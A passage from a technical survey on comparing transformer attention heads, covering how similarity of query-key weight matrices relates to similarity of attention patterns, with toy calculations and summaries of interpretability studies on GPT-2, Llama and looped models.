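Text with repeated words is enough to reveal this difference, but sometimes a difference doesn't show up in the attention patterns on any text. An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head that has changed the keys. Elhage and colleagues note that models that add position vectors to the residual stream can use a second algorithm. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position vector, and a later head then attends to the position one step after it. Both kinds of induction head attend to the token after the earlier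 occurrence, even on repeated random tokens. Replacing the earlier heads' outputs with values from another text can distinguish them. Changing the previous-token head's output should redirect the attention of only the first kind, and changing the copied position should redirect the attention of only the second.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used this method to study how nine language models retrieve facts from a prompt. Suppose a text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A model could arrive at "tea" by retrieving the object in the fourth clause, the object that goes with "Tim", or a token that an earlier layer has already identified as the answer.

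The researchers then took the vector at the last token of a different text and inserted it into this one. In the other text, Ann was in the second clause and loved pie, and the question was about her. After the swap, the route by position led to "jam", the route by name to "ale" and the direct route to "pie". The models used a mixture of the three. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 20 clauses in the prompt, position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle.

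This shows that trained models carry several signals pointing to the same token. The experiment replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, so it doesn't identify two heads that read different signals.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* looks more closely at individual heads. Heads 0 and 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small both attend to names. The post describes one query feature that makes prepositions and conjunctions attend to names, and another that makes titles attend to them. Head 0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. The authors suggest that this may be why the model has so many heads that seem to do the same job. Two heads could have the same attention pattern on sentences that end in "gave a drink to" but different patterns after a title.

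### Scores on different scales

Multiplying W_QK by 4 leaves its Frobenius cosine with the original at 1 but multiplies every score by 4. In the toy example, the scores (2, 1, 0) become (8, 4, 0), and the weights change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to about (0.982, 0.018, 0.0003). The cosine between the two rows of weights is still 0.94, because both heads attend mainly to the first token, but their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.15 bits.

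The effect can be much larger on longer texts. Suppose one token out of 100 has a score of 2 and the others have scores of 0. That token gets 7% of the attention, because the other 99 together outweigh it. Multiplying the scores by 4 raises its share to 97%, and the cosine between the attention rows before and after scaling is 0.60.

Scale matters less when attention is already concentrated. If the original scores are (20, 10, 0), the first token gets more than 99.99% of the attention both before and after the multiplication. Friedman and colleagues tested the limit of infinite scale in their bracket models by giving all the attention to the token with the highest score. This barely changed the results on familiar structures or on new structures of familiar depth. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, however, the altered models differed from the originals and were slightly more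 accurate. There, the original head sometimes gave its highest score to the correct bracket but too much attention to others.

One can test for a difference in scale by comparing the logarithms of the ratios between attention weights. In the toy example, log(0.665/0.245) is 1 for the first head and log(0.982/0.018) is 4 for the second. If two heads differ only in scale, the second head's log ratio is the same multiple of the first head's for every pair of tokens in every row. Dividing the second head's scores by this multiple should then make the patterns match. In a model with query biases, this works only if the bias term W_K^T b_Q has grown by the same factor as W_QK.

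*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found that QK matrix norms in GPT-2 small fall with depth, so heads in trained models do differ in scale. But this does not show that any two heads differ only in scale.

### Small weights on large inputs

An unused direction hides a large difference between two matrices. The opposite can also happen, when the inputs vary so much along a direction that a tiny difference has a large effect. Let the second head now have

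W_QK2 = e1 e2^T + 0.05 e3 e3^T

Its Frobenius cosine with the toy head is 0.999. Suppose the same three vectors as before now have third coordinates of −10, 10 and 10. For the query at the third position, the extra term adds 0.05 × 10 × (−10) = −5 to the first score and 5 to each of the other two. The scores change from (2, 1, 0) to (−3, 6, 5), and the weights from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to about (0.0001, 0.731, 0.269), so the first token loses almost all of its attention.

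The softmax adds to the effect, since it turns a difference of 10 between two scores into a ratio of about 22,000 between their weights. But the coordinate has to vary between keys. Otherwise the extra term adds the same amount to every score in the row, which leaves the weights unchanged.

A coordinate of 10 is large but possible. In GPT-2 small, the squared coordinates of a vector sum to about 768 after normalisation and before the gains, so this coordinate would account for 13% of the total.

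*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a related warning about reading importance from the weights. How much a pair of features contributes to the score depends on how strongly the features are active, which the weights don't show. This supports the argument, but it is not evidence that two trained heads with nearly equal matrices have different patterns for this reason.

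To find a case where a small difference between two heads' query-key matrices produces a large difference in their attention patterns, one could split the difference between the heads' scores into contributions from the singular directions of W_QK2 − W_QK1. A direction with a small singular value but a large contribution is a candidate. To test it, one could replace the input vectors' component along that direction with its average, for both heads, and recompute the patterns. If the patterns now agree, that direction was responsible for the difference.

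### Equal matrices in different layers

Suppose the toy head appears in two layers with the same weights. In the earlier layer, it receives the vectors (0, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its attention weights are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Another part of the model then adds (0, 2) to the second token's vector, which becomes (0, 3). In the later layer, the head's scores are (2, 3, 0) and its attention weights are about (0.259, 0.705, 0.035), so it attends mainly to the second token instead of the first.

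To test directly whether the two heads' patterns differ because of their inputs, one can record the earlier head's input vectors, pass them through the later head's QK circuit, and compare the resulting attention pattern with the earlier head's. Each head must keep its own normalisation gains. If the patterns now agree, the original difference came from the inputs.

Two ordinary trained heads are unlikely to have equal matrices, but some models share weights between layers. *ALBERT* (2019) introduced a variant of BERT that can use the same attention weights in every layer. Sharing these weights raised the average score on a set of language tasks by 0.1 points in one configuration and lowered it by 0.7 points in another, so separate QK matrices were not essential to the model's performance. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the shared heads produced different patterns in different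 layers or the model needed less variety.

Looped language models allow a more direct comparison. They pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token, so each head runs repeatedly with the same weights but different inputs. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight such models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In one test, they put the answer to a question in the prompt and measured how much attention the last token gave to that answer in the last layer of the block.

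In Ouro-1.4B, this attention grew sixteenfold within two passes, to about twice what evenly spread attention would give. It fell to 1% of that even level in another model, LoopUS, and stayed close to the even level throughout in two others, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. The same QK matrices can therefore produce very different amounts of attention to the same tokens, but they don't have to. The researchers also concluded that no model's heads changed roles between passes, so a head can apparently keep its general role while its attention to a particular phrase changes a great deal.

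How far a pattern can change depends on how far the inputs change. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove a bound on this. Let the columns of X and X' be a head's input vectors on two passes. The difference between the two score matrices is

[(X' − X)^T W_QK X' + X^T W_QK (X' − X)] / √d_h

If X and X' both have norm at most B, the norm of this difference is at most 2B ‖W_QK‖ ‖X' − X‖ / √d_h. The softmax can increase it by at most a bounded factor, so as the inputs settle, the pattern must settle too. The bound is looser for a head with a larger QK matrix, so scale matters here too. The converse does not hold, because the inputs can change a great deal without affecting the pattern.

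Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns across passes in four looped models, using mathematical word problems. In three of the models, the residual stream quickly approached a fixed state for each layer, but in Ouro it kept drifting. Over eight passes, each layer's patterns in all four models were still most similar to the same layer's patterns on other passes. Ouro's patterns did not remain similar on later passes, as one would expect if the drift in its inputs eventually changed where its heads attend.

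A model can carry out different steps on different inputs even though its weights stay the same. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a small looped model trained to follow a path of eight steps through a graph. On one walk, its prediction moved forward mainly one node per loop, and on another mainly two. The experiment did not measure attention, so it does not show whether the heads' attention patterns changed.

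Heads in different layers can also have the same attention pattern despite having different query-key circuits, because their inputs differ. If a feature lies along e1 in an early layer and along e2 in a later one, heads with the QK matrices e1 e1^T and e2 e2^T can have the same pattern, although neither would respond to the feature in the other's layer. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most heads have attention patterns that closely match those of a head in another layer, while the layers' internal representations remain distinct. Different QK matrices that compensate for different inputs would produce this result, but so would heads that attend mainly to a sink or to a fixed distance, whatever else the representations contain. Feeding both heads the same vectors would help here too, since patterns that match only because each head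 suits its own layer should then differ.

When two heads have a high Frobenius cosine but different patterns, a sensible first step is to give them the same inputs, which heads in the same layer already have. If the patterns still differ, the log ratios show whether a single scale factor explains the remaining difference. Searching for individual directions is worthwhile only after that check. For two heads in different layers, the patterns may match only after both the inputs are made the same and the scale is changed.

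## Can circuits be compared on the inputs that heads actually receive?

Comparing two QK matrices directly gives all directions equal weight, whether they appear in the heads' inputs constantly or never. One way to correct this is to weight each direction by how much the heads' input vectors vary along it. Another is to split each attention score into contributions from interpretable features and compare those contributions. Both methods need the heads' weights and a sample of text.

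### Weighting the matrices by their inputs

Let x be a random query input and y a random key input, drawn independently, and let E[ ] denote an average. The second-moment matrices S_x = E[x x^T] and S_y = E[y y^T] record how large each coordinate usually is and which coordinates vary together. Leaving out the division by √d_h, the product of two heads' scores for the same pair of vectors is

(x^T W_QK1 y)(x^T W_QK2 y) = y^T W_QK1^T x x^T W_QK2 y = tr(W_QK1^T x x^T W_QK2 y y^T)

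Because x and y are independent, we can average x x^T and y y^T separately:

E[(x^T W_QK1 y)(x^T W_QK2 y)] = tr(W_QK1^T S_x W_QK2 S_y)

Dividing this quantity by the square roots of its values for each head paired with itself gives a weighted cosine. If S_x and S_y are both the identity, this is the ordinary Frobenius cosine.

*A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) derive the corresponding formula for the mean squared difference between two sets of scores, tr(D^T S_x D S_y), where D is the difference between the QK matrices. Both use it to compress a head while changing its scores as little as possible. The weighted cosine, derived here to extend their formula to pairs of heads, is not an established measure. The squared difference is also worth reporting because, unlike a cosine, it detects differences in scale.

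Suppose one head matches names, with W_QK1 = e1 e1^T, and another matches capital letters, with W_QK2 = e2 e2^T. Suppose also that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95 among queries and among keys. The weighted product of the two heads is then 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and each head's product with itself is 1, so their similarity is about 0.90, compared with 0 without weighting. If the features were correlated only among queries, the similarity would still be 0, so weighting only one side is not enough.

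The same formula handles unused directions and small weights on large inputs. In the last two rows of this table, the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0, and the first two coordinates have variance 1.

| QK matrices | Inputs | Frobenius cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 e1^T and e2 e2^T | correlation of 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| e1 e2^T and e1 e2^T + 3 e3 e3^T | third coordinate has standard deviation 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.9996 |
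| e1 e2^T and e1 e2^T + 0.05 e3 e3^T | third coordinate has standard deviation 10 | 0.999 | 0.20 |

The calculation does not require any d by d matrices. If q and k are the first head's query and key, and q' and k' are the second head's, the weighted product equals

tr(E[q q'^T] E[k' k^T])

Each average is a d_h by d_h matrix that one can accumulate while running the model. This version includes query biases automatically. It also works for heads in different layers, since each head's queries and keys come from the vectors it receives.

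### Centring the keys

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) writes each query and each key as a mean plus a specific part, which splits every score into four terms. The softmax cancels the two terms that contain the mean key. Replacing S_y with the covariance S_y − μμ^T, where μ is the mean key input, removes those terms from the comparison.

The earlier heads with key weights (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5) had a Frobenius cosine of only 0.20, although their patterns always agree. With centred keys, their weighted cosine is 1, because the input on which they differ never varies and so has zero covariance. Subtracting each text's own mean key is better still, because a component that is constant within a text does not affect the pattern, even if it varies between texts. The queries should not be centred, because that would remove the term that combines the mean query with each key, which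 affects the pattern as a query bias does.

RoPE requires two changes. The weighted product becomes the average over distances of

tr(R(t)^T E[q q'^T] R(t) E[k' k^T])

Zhang averages a single head's query matrix over 128 distances in this way. The mean key also has to stay in, because with RoPE neither it nor a key bias cancels. Alternatively, one can compute the scores on each text and subtract each row's mean.

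### Does the weighting help to predict attention?

Zhang's compression experiments provide indirect evidence that a small difference between circuits is a much better sign of similar attention when the difference is weighted by the inputs the heads receive. Zhang compressed each key in the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 128 numbers to 32 and measured how many of the 64 most-attended positions the compressed keys still identified. When the compression used only the weights, the median head kept 37% of these positions. Preserving as much of the variation in the keys as possible raised this to 75%. Weighting by both queries and keys raised it to 80%, and also averaging over RoPE's rotations raised it to 86%. These experiments compared each head only with a compressed copy of itself.

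Despite the independence assumption, the formula gives the exact average over all pairs of positions if every position in a text attends to every other and S_x and S_y come from that text. Wong and colleagues use this setting. The formula becomes approximate when a causal mask removes the later keys, or when pooling S_x and S_y over many texts pairs queries with keys from other texts.

Pooling across texts can change the result a lot. Suppose half of all texts contain only the vectors e1 and −e1, in equal numbers, and the other half only e2 and −e2. The heads e1 e1^T and e1 e1^T + e1 e2^T always give the same scores, because no text contains both a query along e1 and a key along e2. The pooled matrices include this combination anyway, so the weighted cosine is only 0.71. Computing the products separately for each text and averaging them gives the correct value of 1.

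Zhang tested the assumption by predicting how much of each head's mean squared score the compression would preserve. Across the 1,024 heads, the predictions correlated at 0.997 with the measured values, and the median error was 0.0009. This is encouraging, but that error may not be small relative to the compression error, which was only 0.0008 to 0.005 of the mean squared score, depending on distance, in a related test on longer text. Neither test compared two different heads.

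### What the weighted cosine misses

The weighted cosine also leaves out the softmax, which is a larger omission. It counts a disagreement between two heads on very low scores as much as one on high scores, although only the second affects where a head attends. Suppose two heads have the scores (10, 0, −5) and (10, −5, 0) in one row. Both give the first token more than 99.99% of their attention, but their centred scores have a cosine of only 0.79.

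When two heads' scores differ only slightly before the softmax, the KL divergence between their attention rows, in natural logarithms, is about half the variance of the score differences, with each key weighted by the attention it receives. The comparison could use these weights, but they depend on the query and key together, so S_x and S_y would no longer be enough to compute it. The result would also be close to a direct comparison of patterns.

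Attention sinks cause a related problem. A sink is a single key among perhaps thousands, so it contributes very little to S_y even when it receives most of the attention. In a text of about 32,000 tokens, Zhang found that the first token was among the 128 highest-scoring keys for 98% of head-query pairs. Compression based on the two weighted matrices kept it there in only 34% of cases when the matrices came from the whole text. Averaging over RoPE's rotations raised this to 99%. Comparing heads' scores for the sink separately is safer.

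Weighting by data also hides differences that appear only on inputs outside the data. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that a similarity measure should not depend on a dataset for this reason. They trained an image classifier to label any digit as 9 if the picture contained a small black diamond. Existing measures did not detect the change when given only ordinary pictures or the raw weights. Their own measure, which assumes normally distributed inputs with no preferred direction, did. It requires networks without a softmax, so it does not apply to ordinary attention heads. But their argument is a good reason to report the unweighted cosine alongside the weighted one, since a low unweighted value suggests that the heads might differ on other inputs.

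A weighted cosine also needs its own baseline, since heads can look related merely because their inputs vary in few directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a data-weighted Frobenius cosine to compare only the OV circuits of heads, and it weights the random matrices in its baseline by the same data. For random QK matrices, the standard deviation of the weighted cosine is roughly 1/√(D_x D_y), where D = (tr S)² / tr(S²) is the effective number of directions in the inputs. If D were 20 for both queries and keys, the standard deviation would be 0.05, compared with 0.0013 for the unweighted cosine in GPT-2 small.

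### Splitting scores into pairs of features

A weighted cosine does not identify which behaviours two heads share. The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues provide this information for individual scores. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x_i = sum over a of f_a(i) u_a + β + r_i

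Here f_a(i) is the activation of feature a at position i, u_a is its direction, β is a constant vector and r_i is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both the query and the key gives

x_i^T W_QK x_j = sum over a and c of f_a(i) f_c(j) u_a^T W_QK u_c + terms with β or r

The researchers then sort the terms by size and examine the features in the largest ones. The factor u_a^T W_QK u_c depends only on the weights and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same decomposition and calls this factor, divided by √d_h, an attention potential.

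Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. In one prompt, "Aunt Sally" appears earlier and the model has to complete a second "Aunt". The heads that carry "Sally" forward combined a general search for names with a more specific one for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of about 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Fewer than half as many heads were needed for this effect when the researchers froze the other heads' patterns, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

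In another experiment, researchers found heads whose circuits are nearly opposite. They asked the model either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right, and others when it was wrong. The pair of features for yellow and banana raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's, while the pair for red and banana did the reverse. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries shifted their attention accordingly and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A comparison of circuits has to keep the signs of the feature pairs' contributions, because the two groups would look similar if only the sizes were used.

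QK attributions explain attention scores, but how much a head attends to a token also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the interactions that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Their case studies also leave out position, and in the multiple-choice example, reconstruction errors obscured how the model recognised the correct answer.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method that doesn't need a trained dictionary. The researcher first chooses a feature, such as an item's category. Each query is then paired with one key that matches it in this feature and one that doesn't, with everything else held constant. The method averages q k^T separately over many matching and non-matching pairs, then subtracts one average from the other. The singular vectors of the difference show which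 query and key directions the head uses to match the feature. In a toy model with two features, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one key to the other. But the features became mixed when the head had too few dimensions for both, and the method can only find features that researchers choose to test.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) instead uses the head's own singular vectors. In its toy model, a few of these vectors accounted for the head's attention only when relevant features were present. Attention in the heads of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, generally became concentrated in fewer singular vectors during training.

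### Learning which pairs matter

A sparse autoencoder learns features that reconstruct the residual stream, much of which may be irrelevant to attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trains features in two steps to reconstruct attention patterns.

The first step is to train one network for queries and another for keys. Each takes the residual stream as input, activates a small number of features and outputs queries or keys for all the heads in the layer. The main objective is to reproduce the original attention patterns. Two further objectives pair reconstructed queries with original keys, and original queries with reconstructed keys, so that the networks do not learn queries and keys that are rotated relative to the originals.

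The second step is to find the pairs of features that matter. For each head, the trained networks give a table of how much each pair of query and key features would add to the attention score if both were present at unit strength. The table doesn't show how strong the features usually are or whether they ever occur together in the right order, so the post warns against simply choosing the largest entries. Instead, it trains a mask that removes as many entries as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate.

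In GPT-2 small, this left between 25,000 and 51,000 entries per layer. Replacing the original patterns with those reconstructed in the first step barely affected the model's predictions. One frequently active query feature made several heads attend to the first token, which suggests that attending to this sink is not just a fixed bias.

However, 80–95% of the features never became active, and many of the rest were hard to interpret. The authors think the networks were probably poorly trained, so the number of entries that remained may depend as much on how they were trained as on GPT-2.

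### Comparing two lists of feature pairs

To compare two heads in the same layer, one can express both in the same features and list how much each pair contributes to each head's scores. Suppose the lists contain three pairs:

| Query feature and key feature | Weight in head A | Weight in head B | Typical product of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| preposition and name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| title and name | 1 | 0 | 1 |
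| month and code symbol | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The cosine of the raw weights is −0.91, almost entirely because of the third pair, which never occurs in text. Multiplying each weight by the typical product of activations gives (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which have a cosine of 0.89. Both heads make prepositions attend to names, but only head A does the same for titles.

Heads 0 and 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small are a real pair of this kind. Their OV circuits differ because head 0 copies names and head 7 lowers the logits of names it attends to. Bilinear sparse dictionary learning found that the same pair of features was the most active in both heads when they attended to names, so their lists share their most important entry on these sentences.

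Such a comparison can still underestimate the similarity of two heads that rely on different but correlated features, such as names and capital letters, because their lists have no pair in common. The weighted cosine includes these correlations, so a high value for heads with different lists suggests that their features are correlated. Reporting how much of each head's score the listed pairs explain also helps, since two heads can have the same list but differ in the rest of their scores.

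### Behaviours spread over several heads

Comparing heads one pair at a time assumes that a head is a natural unit. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it often is not. They trained 100,000 features to predict the output of an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked less interpretable. Features for induction mostly used the known induction heads, often in nearly identical proportions.

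These features use the model's own attention patterns, so they do not explain how the patterns arise. To address this, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct each pattern from pairs of query and key features, with each query feature interacting only with its matching key feature. With one direction per feature, they could not reproduce the patterns accurately using a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some of these were specific, such as one for syllables that start with C or K. The researchers suspected that single directions were too simple and turned to features with several dimensions. Short lists of feature pairs may therefore leave out much of what a head does.

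*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights instead of the activations. It splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer into parts, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and can contribute to every head. Training favours parts that are unnecessary on most inputs. Each head's QK matrix is a sum over the same pairs of query and key parts, with coefficients that depend on the head and the distance. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by the activations in a text gives that pair's contribution to a score.

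The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In layer 1, head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called the previous-token head. But the pair of parts behind this behaviour also favoured recent tokens in several other heads. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The same query part, paired with a key part for punctuation and other boundaries, made heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back and head 4 to boundaries much further away. Heads can therefore share a pair but use it at different distances, and a list of pairs without distances would not show this difference.

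To compare coefficients across heads, the researchers subtract each head's mean and divide by its standard deviation, reasoning that each head has its own softmax. But a softmax does not cancel differences in scale, so predicting how concentrated each head's attention will be also requires the unstandardised values.

The parts also depend partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with a different random seed, the directions in one run had an average cosine of about 0.5 with their closest matches in the other, compared with 0.13 before training. Lists of parts from separate decompositions are therefore hard to compare, even for the same head. Heads in the same layer share one decomposition, so this problem doesn't arise when comparing them. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether their similarity depends on which parts one run happened to find.

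## How far do the two comparisons agree in trained models?

The most direct test would be to compute two similarities for every pair of heads in a model, one from their QK matrices and one from their attention patterns, and correlate them. No published study seems to do this. One study checks whether the pairs of heads with the most similar weights also have the most similar patterns, and another checks whether heads with the same known behaviour have similar weights. Others test whether a single head's weights predict its behaviour. Together, these studies suggest that the two comparisons agree well for some heads, such as induction heads, and poorly for others.

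### The most similar pairs in Llama 2

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, come closest to a direct test. They wanted to choose which heads could share weights to save memory. In Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models, they compared attention patterns on English–French translations, commonsense questions and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, using the cosine of the flattened patterns. The most similar layers reached about 0.90, and several pairs of heads reached nearly 0.99. To compare weights, they joined each head's W_Q and W_K into one vector and took the cosine between heads. They concluded that the heads with the most similar weights also have very similar patterns on all three datasets.

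For Llama-2-7B, the paper also reports the overlap between the two rankings, which is the share of the K most similar pairs of heads by weights that are also among the K most similar by patterns. The measurement was repeated five times, each time with 100 random examples from a dataset. The overlap was 100% for translation, 91.30% for commonsense questions and 100% for pronouns. The paper does not give a correlation across all pairs.

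They also don't give K or the overlap expected by chance. An overlap of 91.30% could be 21 matches out of 23, so K may have been as small as 23. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which form more than 500,000 pairs, so two random selections of 23 pairs would almost never have one in common. The agreement is far better than chance, but with K = 23 it would concern fewer than one pair in 20,000. It doesn't show whether the two comparisons agree on pairs with moderately similar weights, or on the many pairs with similar patterns that were not selected.

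The cosine of stored weights is also a problematic measure, because it can change when the circuit does not, even in a model with RoPE such as Llama 2. Rotating a head's queries and keys by 90 degrees in every frequency plane leaves its scores the same at every distance, but the cosine between the old and new weights is exactly zero. A low cosine is therefore uninformative, but a cosine close to 1 means that two heads have nearly the same stored weights, and therefore nearly the same QK matrix, up to scale. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. For example, two heads with the same W_Q and unrelated W_K of the same size have a cosine of 0.5, although the cosine of their QK matrices is close to zero.

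Cao and colleagues write that, to choose heads to share, they compute weight similarity on ten samples of Wikipedia text and average the results. This is puzzling because the cosine of fixed weights does not depend on any text. The description may be wrong, but if the scores came from queries and keys on those samples, their agreement with the attention patterns would be less surprising. The pattern measure also includes attention sinks and the causal mask, so a cosine of 0.99 may come mostly from the first token.

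### Similar patterns from dissimilar queries and keys

*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* compares layers at successive steps of the attention calculation. Similarity between layers of the same model rose suddenly when the queries were multiplied by the keys, and fell again when the attention weights were multiplied by the values. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights of neighbouring layers stayed below 0.05. Similarity was lower between heads with the same number in each layer, and recovered when each head was matched with its most similar counterpart.

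The sudden rise could mean that layers with different query-key circuits produce the same patterns. It could also come entirely from the heads' different internal coordinates, which cancel when queries are multiplied by keys, or from sinks that many heads share. Separating these explanations would require comparing the QK matrices themselves, whereas this experiment compared activations.

### Heads with the same behaviour in GPT-2 small

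*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tests whether similarity in weights can recover groups of heads whose behaviour is already known. The groups are seven classes adapted from Wang and colleagues' study of the "Mary and John" sentences, and they contain 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The researchers ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by PK, which measures the overlap between the subspaces that two weight matrices span, and checked how highly pairs from the same class ranked.

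They used two standard measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random pair from the class ranks above a random pair from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC measures how many of the highest-ranked pairs belong to the class, by averaging precision over all levels of recall. At each point in the ranking, precision is the fraction of pairs so far that belong to the class, and recall is the fraction of the class's pairs found so far. Guessing gives a PR-AUC of roughly the class's share of all pairs, which is tiny here.

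The two measures can differ greatly for the same ranking. Suppose a class has 15 pairs, all ranked just below 200 other pairs. The ROC-AUC is 0.98, but precision never exceeds 7%, so someone reading the list from the top would mostly find unrelated heads.

Averaged over the seven classes and over query, key, value and output weights, PK had a PR-AUC of 0.047 and a ROC-AUC of 0.809. The seven classes contain 101 pairs, so the average chance level for PR-AUC is about 0.0014, and PK's score is more than 30 times that. Procrustes similarity, the best of the four other measures, had a PR-AUC of 0.038. Even with PK's ROC-AUC of 0.809, about 2,000 unrelated pairs rank above a same-class pair on average.

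No measure can have a PR-AUC of 1 for every class in this test, because pairs from the other six classes count as errors. A measure that gave all 101 same-class pairs a score of 1 and all other pairs a score of 0 would have a precision of 1/7, or 0.14, averaged over the classes.

Value and output weights have no direct effect on where a head attends, so the separate results for queries and keys are more relevant:

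| Class | Pairs | Chance PR-AUC | PR-AUC, queries | PR-AUC, keys | ROC-AUC, queries | ROC-AUC, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.453 | 0.360 |
| Previous-token | 45 | 0.0044 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.748 | 0.732 |
| Induction | 15 | 0.0015 | 0.199 | 0.685 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Name mover | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.952 | 0.985 |
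| Backup name mover | 28 | 0.0027 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.922 | 0.926 |
| S-inhibition | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| Mean | 14.4 | 0.0014 | 0.053 | 0.115 | 0.856 | 0.851 |

Name movers copy the correct name, negative name movers lower its logit, and backup name movers take over when the name movers are disabled. The four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

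Induction heads have by far the clearest result. Their key weights read from similar subspaces, and only about 20 unrelated pairs outrank the average pair of induction heads. Without induction heads, the mean PR-AUC for keys would fall from 0.115 to 0.020.

Previous-token heads did much worse, although they are also classified by their attention patterns. The researchers fed the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured each head's attention to the previous token. One head, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), gave that token 99% of its attention, but the other nine in the class gave it only 33% to 53%. Five of the six induction heads had induction scores of at least 0.85 on the same sequences. The low overlap between previous-token heads may therefore partly reflect real differences in their patterns, not only different circuits that produce the same pattern.

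The composition formula, applied to pairs of QK matrices, did better than PK on previous-token heads, with a PR-AUC of 0.052 for queries and 0.111 for keys. This formula gives more weight to strong directions, so previous-token heads may share a few of those, perhaps ones that represent position, and differ in the rest. The experiment did not include the Frobenius cosine of the QK matrices, so it didn't test whether heads in a class also pair query and key features in the same way.

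Depth could explain some of the high scores. Name movers are all in layers 9 and 10, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and induction heads in layers 5 to 7. In GPT-2 small, overlap between queries and between keys within a layer increases with depth, so two late heads can have a high PK regardless of their function. The only class with a ROC-AUC below 0.5 is the duplicate-token heads, two of which are in layer 0 and one in layer 3.

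The labels also make the task harder than a comparison with attention patterns would be. A name mover and a negative name mover count as an unrelated pair, although both attend to names in the same way. Each head has only one label, even if it has several functions, so four of the ten heads with the highest induction scores are in other classes instead of the induction class. One of them, the name mover L9H9, has a higher induction score than L5H0, which is in the induction class. If PK ranks these two heads as similar, that counts as a mistake.

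The researchers repeated the test on two other models, again averaging over all four weight types. PK had a PR-AUC of 0.027 in BLOOM-560M and 0.032 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the highest of the five measures in both. Its ROC-AUC was 0.866 in BLOOM and 0.781 in Qwen2, slightly lower than that of at least one version of the composition score in each model. They give more weight to PR-AUC because so few pairs belong to a class. Many pairs in Qwen2 have the maximum key overlap by design because the model uses grouped-query attention. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters.

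### How strongly a head can respond to distance

A single head's weights can also predict what kind of attention pattern it will have. Bento does this for models with RoPE, using the measure of position dependence mentioned earlier, which he calls ρ:

ρ = average over t of ‖W_QK(t) − W_QK(0)‖_F² / ‖W_QK(0)‖_F²

The average uses the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's maximum context length. This spacing gives fast and slow frequency planes similar influence. If ρ is zero, distance does not affect the head's scores at any of these distances.

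The two heads in the earlier RoPE example have the same QK matrix at distance 0, but over distances up to 1,024, ρ is about 0.00001 for the head that stores its feature in the slowest plane and 1.7 for the head that stores it in the fastest. ρ can exceed 1 because it compares the changing part with the matrix at distance 0, rather than with the whole.

Bento calculated ρ for every head in four models and compared it with an induction score from repeated random sequences:

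| Model | Rank correlation of ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
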